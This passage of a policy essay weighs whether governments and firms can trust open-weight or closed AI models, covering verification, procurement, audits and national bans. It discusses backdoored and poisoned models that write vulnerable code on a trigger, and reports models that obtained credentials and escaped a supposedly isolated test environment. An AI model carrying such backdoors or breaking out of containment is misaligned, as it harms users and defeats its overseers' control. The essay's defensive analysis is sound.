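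| Can the user check... | Closed API | Open weights | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| that this is the advertised model? | Only indirectly, from its answers | Yes, by comparing hashes | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| that the model has not changed since the last test? | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| the model's internals? | No | Yes | Yes |
| whether the training data includes a certain text? | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, in the published data |
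| that the stated data produced the weights? | No | No | Partly, by repeating some of the training |
| that there is no hidden backdoor? | No | No | No |

An API supplier could also treat one customer differently. For example, it could send one ministry's requests to an altered model for a week and then switch back, and the ministry would have little to examine afterwards. A developer who publishes weights gives everyone the same file. To target that ministry, the developer would have to build in a trigger that the ministry's requests would activate, and the evidence would stay in every copy for anyone to find later.

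So if a customer distrusts an open-weight model because nobody can verify it, they have no reason to trust an API more. But that doesn't mean open-weight models can be trusted with every task.

Zingg and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model may let government officials inspect its training data and code under a confidentiality agreement. A South Korean agency might therefore learn more about a closed Korean model than about Qwen. Zingg and colleagues list HyperCLOVA X THINK, a fully closed Korean model, as built for sovereignty. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the records were true.

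### Unverified chips and software

States already depend on foreign chips, operating systems and networks that they can't fully verify. Brookings (2026) describes choke points at every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to models and talent. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries map what they depend on, spread their purchases among suppliers and make it easy to switch.

A state that waited for complete verification could hardly use computers, which is a good reason to reject the second premise as first stated. But each unverified part adds its own risk, so the same argument gives weaker support for accepting an unverified model for a particular job.

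Having several suppliers also solves only part of the problem. Lawfare compares China's open-weight models to Ethiopia's telephone network, which the country built with a Chinese supplier without competitive bidding. Ethiopia lost so much leverage that it split the next contract between two Chinese companies. This restored some of its bargaining power, but Ethiopia still did not know what either company's equipment was doing. Similarly, an organisation that can switch between Qwen and Mistral's models is well protected against one supplier stopping its releases but knows little about how either model will behave.

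### Where isolation works and where it fails

Another reply is that a model with no network connection can do little harm. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make the related argument that much of the near-term risk from AI in cyberattacks comes from how people deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model.

Isolation prevents a hidden behaviour from sending files to an outsider, but only if the isolation works. OpenAI believed that the models which broke into Hugging Face were in an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and got out. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and set them a hacking task, so a document summariser is much less likely to do the same. But the episode shows that an owner should test the barrier as well as the model.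 A summariser that has no tools and only returns text is easier to contain than an agent that can run commands.

Even perfect isolation doesn't protect against flaws in output that people take from the model and use elsewhere. An engineer may copy code from an isolated model to a server connected to the internet, where a planted vulnerability works just as well as if the model had been online. A minister may read a briefing that leaves out one option. The network barrier stops neither, because the organisation wanted the code and the briefing, so the organisation has to check them to protect itself.

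### Whether models can check one another

An organisation could have several models check each piece of work. This helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose that a share s of all flaws escapes every model because of a common blind spot, and that each model independently misses a share m of the rest. The share that gets past k models is

s + (1 − s) mᵏ

If s is zero and m is 20%, three models together miss 0.8% of flaws. If s is 10%, they miss 10.7%, and adding more models cannot bring that below 10%.

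Models from different companies may share blind spots because they learned from much of the same web text or from one another. Thinking Machines trained its own base model for Inkling, for example, but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia. Using Inkling to check Kimi K2.5 is therefore a less independent test than their American and Chinese origins suggest. An organisation would need to look at how each model was made before relying on their agreement.

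Cross-checking is most useful against a backdoor in one model. If a phrase makes Qwen write a vulnerable login page, a reviewing model without that backdoor should be as likely to catch the flaw as it would be in any other code, though it may still miss it. Cross-checking is less useful for policy advice, which often has no correct answer to compare with. Three models may agree because the advice is sound or because they all learned the same assumption. Disagreement is easier to use because a person can then examine the points on which the models differ.

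### A firm summarising its own documents

A manufacturer that wants a model to summarise its maintenance reports needs to know that it has the published model file, that loading the file can't run a program, that the machine can't send data out, and that the summaries are accurate. It can check all of this today. It can compare the file's hash with the published one, use a safe file format, and block outgoing connections with ordinary network controls. Staff can then compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the original reports. If they find no serious errors, the rate of serious errors for similar reports is probably below about 1%.

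The firm doesn't need to rule out every backdoor, so a fully open model would add little here. Its own staff wrote the reports, which gives an outsider little chance to insert a trigger, and anyone who doubts a summary can read the original.

The answer changes if the firm gives the model more power. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If the model can delete or send documents, the firm should also test those actions and limit what the model can access. Summaries used to make decisions need care too. For example, if a company uses Google's Gemma to summarise bids from cloud suppliers and Google is one of the bidders, someone should read the bids.

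### A ministry drafting policy advice

A ministry needs evidence of whether a model is slanted on the questions the ministry handles. General safety tests don't provide that, so *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* recommends testing models against a government's own policy texts. It adds that a model's distance from government policy isn't always a fault, since a ministry may want independent analysis. Officials therefore have to decide what they would count as slanted before they test a model.

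A ministry could, for example, give the model old briefings about foreign investment in a port, changing only the investor's nationality. If the model recommends approval more often for an American company than for an otherwise identical Chinese or French one, the ministry should examine why. The difference may be justified, for example by a treaty, but officials should know about it.

Small differences take many runs to detect. When the approval rate is near 50%, the number of independent briefings needed for each nationality is about

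n ≈ 3.92 / D²

where D is the difference in approval rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A gap of 10 percentage points needs about 390 briefings per nationality, and a gap of 2 points needs 9,800. Giving the same briefings to the model under each nationality can reduce these numbers. Computing time is cheap, but few ministries have thousands of suitable briefings, and slight rewordings of one briefing don't count as independent tests.

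A ministry can therefore detect broad slants today, and an official who knows the subject can correct for them. But the ministry can't get good evidence to rule out a slant that appears only under rare conditions. *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, from the European think tank cep, gives the example of a hidden behaviour that activates during a crisis over Taiwan. Practice briefings about such a crisis might not include the condition that triggers it. The model is suitable for first drafts and for finding counterarguments, but in a fast-moving crisis, when officials have little time to check its work, the ministry shouldn't rely on one model to choose the options that reach the minister.

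### A defence body generating code

A defence body's opponent may be able to influence the model and needs only one useful flaw. Zingg and colleagues describe an insider at an honest company who adds poisoned examples to the training data so that the model writes vulnerable code more often. Such an insider could work in Hangzhou, Paris or California.

Suppose the defence body installs 10,000 pieces of model-written code a year, and one in a thousand contains a planted flaw. If reviewers catch 90% of these, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is

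1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

These figures are invented, but they show why a review process that works well for ordinary bugs may not be good enough against an opponent.

To trust the code because of its source, the defence body would need evidence that the model has no such backdoor, and nobody can supply that today. American agencies are in a relatively good position. According to the Atlantic Council, Palantir and Nvidia offer them Nvidia's Nemotron models in secure environments and let them keep the resulting weights. Zingg and colleagues count Nemotron 3 as fully open. But Nvidia has withheld some data that it has no right to redistribute, and language models wrote much of the later training data. An agency can learn a lot about how Nvidia made the model but still can't rule out a planted flaw.

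It can instead verify the code. Engineers can read it, scan it for known types of flaws and test it with unexpected inputs. For the most important parts, they can also require a formal proof. They write down exactly what the program must do, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms each step of a proof that the code does it. Nobody then has to trust the model that wrote the code, even if the same model wrote the proof.

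A proof guarantees only the properties that the engineers specified. For example, a proof that a program sends every message to the right address doesn't show that it keeps the messages secret. Such proofs are practical today for small components such as access controls, but most large systems have no complete specification. A defence body should therefore use model-written code in sensitive systems only where its engineers can check the code thoroughly enough that they don't have to rely on the model's reputation.

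### Independent auditors and procurement rules

Semgrep wants independent auditors for AI models, like the specialists who test the security of ordinary software. Auditors could examine confidential data, filters and training records that a company won't publish, which would help a buyer find out whether a slant came from the scoring rules or the raw data. The defence body would still lack the evidence it needs, because even auditors with full records can't rule out every backdoor. Developers would also have to cooperate, and Alibaba has little reason to open its records to a German auditor unless a valuable contract depends on it.

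Public buyers can offer that contract. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* estimates EU public procurement at about €2 trillion a year. It suggests that buyers should favour models with published safety evaluations and insist on a way out of closed systems. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for each model, listing its architecture, training data sources, fine-tuning history, components and later changes.

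A bill of materials is still only a statement by the supplier, but a false one in a contract gives the buyer a legal claim. Someone who downloads an open-weight model for free usually has no contract with its developer, so the rule has to apply to the company that installs or adapts the model. That company may know no more about the model's training than the customer does. An honest installer would have to write "unknown" in several places, and a ministry could at least treat this as a reason to restrict the model's use.

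Combining the two remedies would work better than either alone. A large buyer could require any developer that wants to bid to open its records to an agreed auditor first. For the manufacturer with its maintenance reports, this would cost more than the risk justifies.

### Domestic models and limits on foreign ones

A domestic developer is subject to the buyer's courts, and a government can demand its records. This is an advantage over a foreign developer, but it doesn't make the weights easier to interpret. A domestic company can still employ a disloyal engineer, collect poisoned web pages or train on a foreign model's answers. A domestic model may also perform worse. CFG puts Mistral's models 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones, and it advises against requiring open models where closed ones are materially better.

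A fully open domestic model gives auditors the most material to examine, and *Project Greenhouse* favours such models because organisations can control every stage of their development. But openness can also help attackers. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker who knows how a developer filters its data can write poisoned documents that pass the filter.

Some governments prefer to exclude foreign models. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. By mid-October it had not done so over distillation by Chinese open-weight developers, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), which describes procurement bans and technical defences instead.

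Nationality is a poor guide to what is in a model. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research showing that country-of-origin labels can hide which earlier models a product depends on and what behaviour it inherited from them. For example, Nvidia, an American company, published the version of GLM-5.2 that helped Hugging Face, but that version is a compressed copy of a Chinese model, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) explains. It also warns that bans invite retaliation. A rule based on nationality would also do nothing about a backdoor in an American or European model.

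There is still a reasonable case for such limits in defence. A state preparing for conflict with China has good reason to avoid models from companies that the Chinese government can give orders to, even without proof that it has given any. A country that fears American pressure has similar reason to avoid American models. India or Brazil might reasonably exclude both countries' models from a few military systems, but would then have to build their own or do without.
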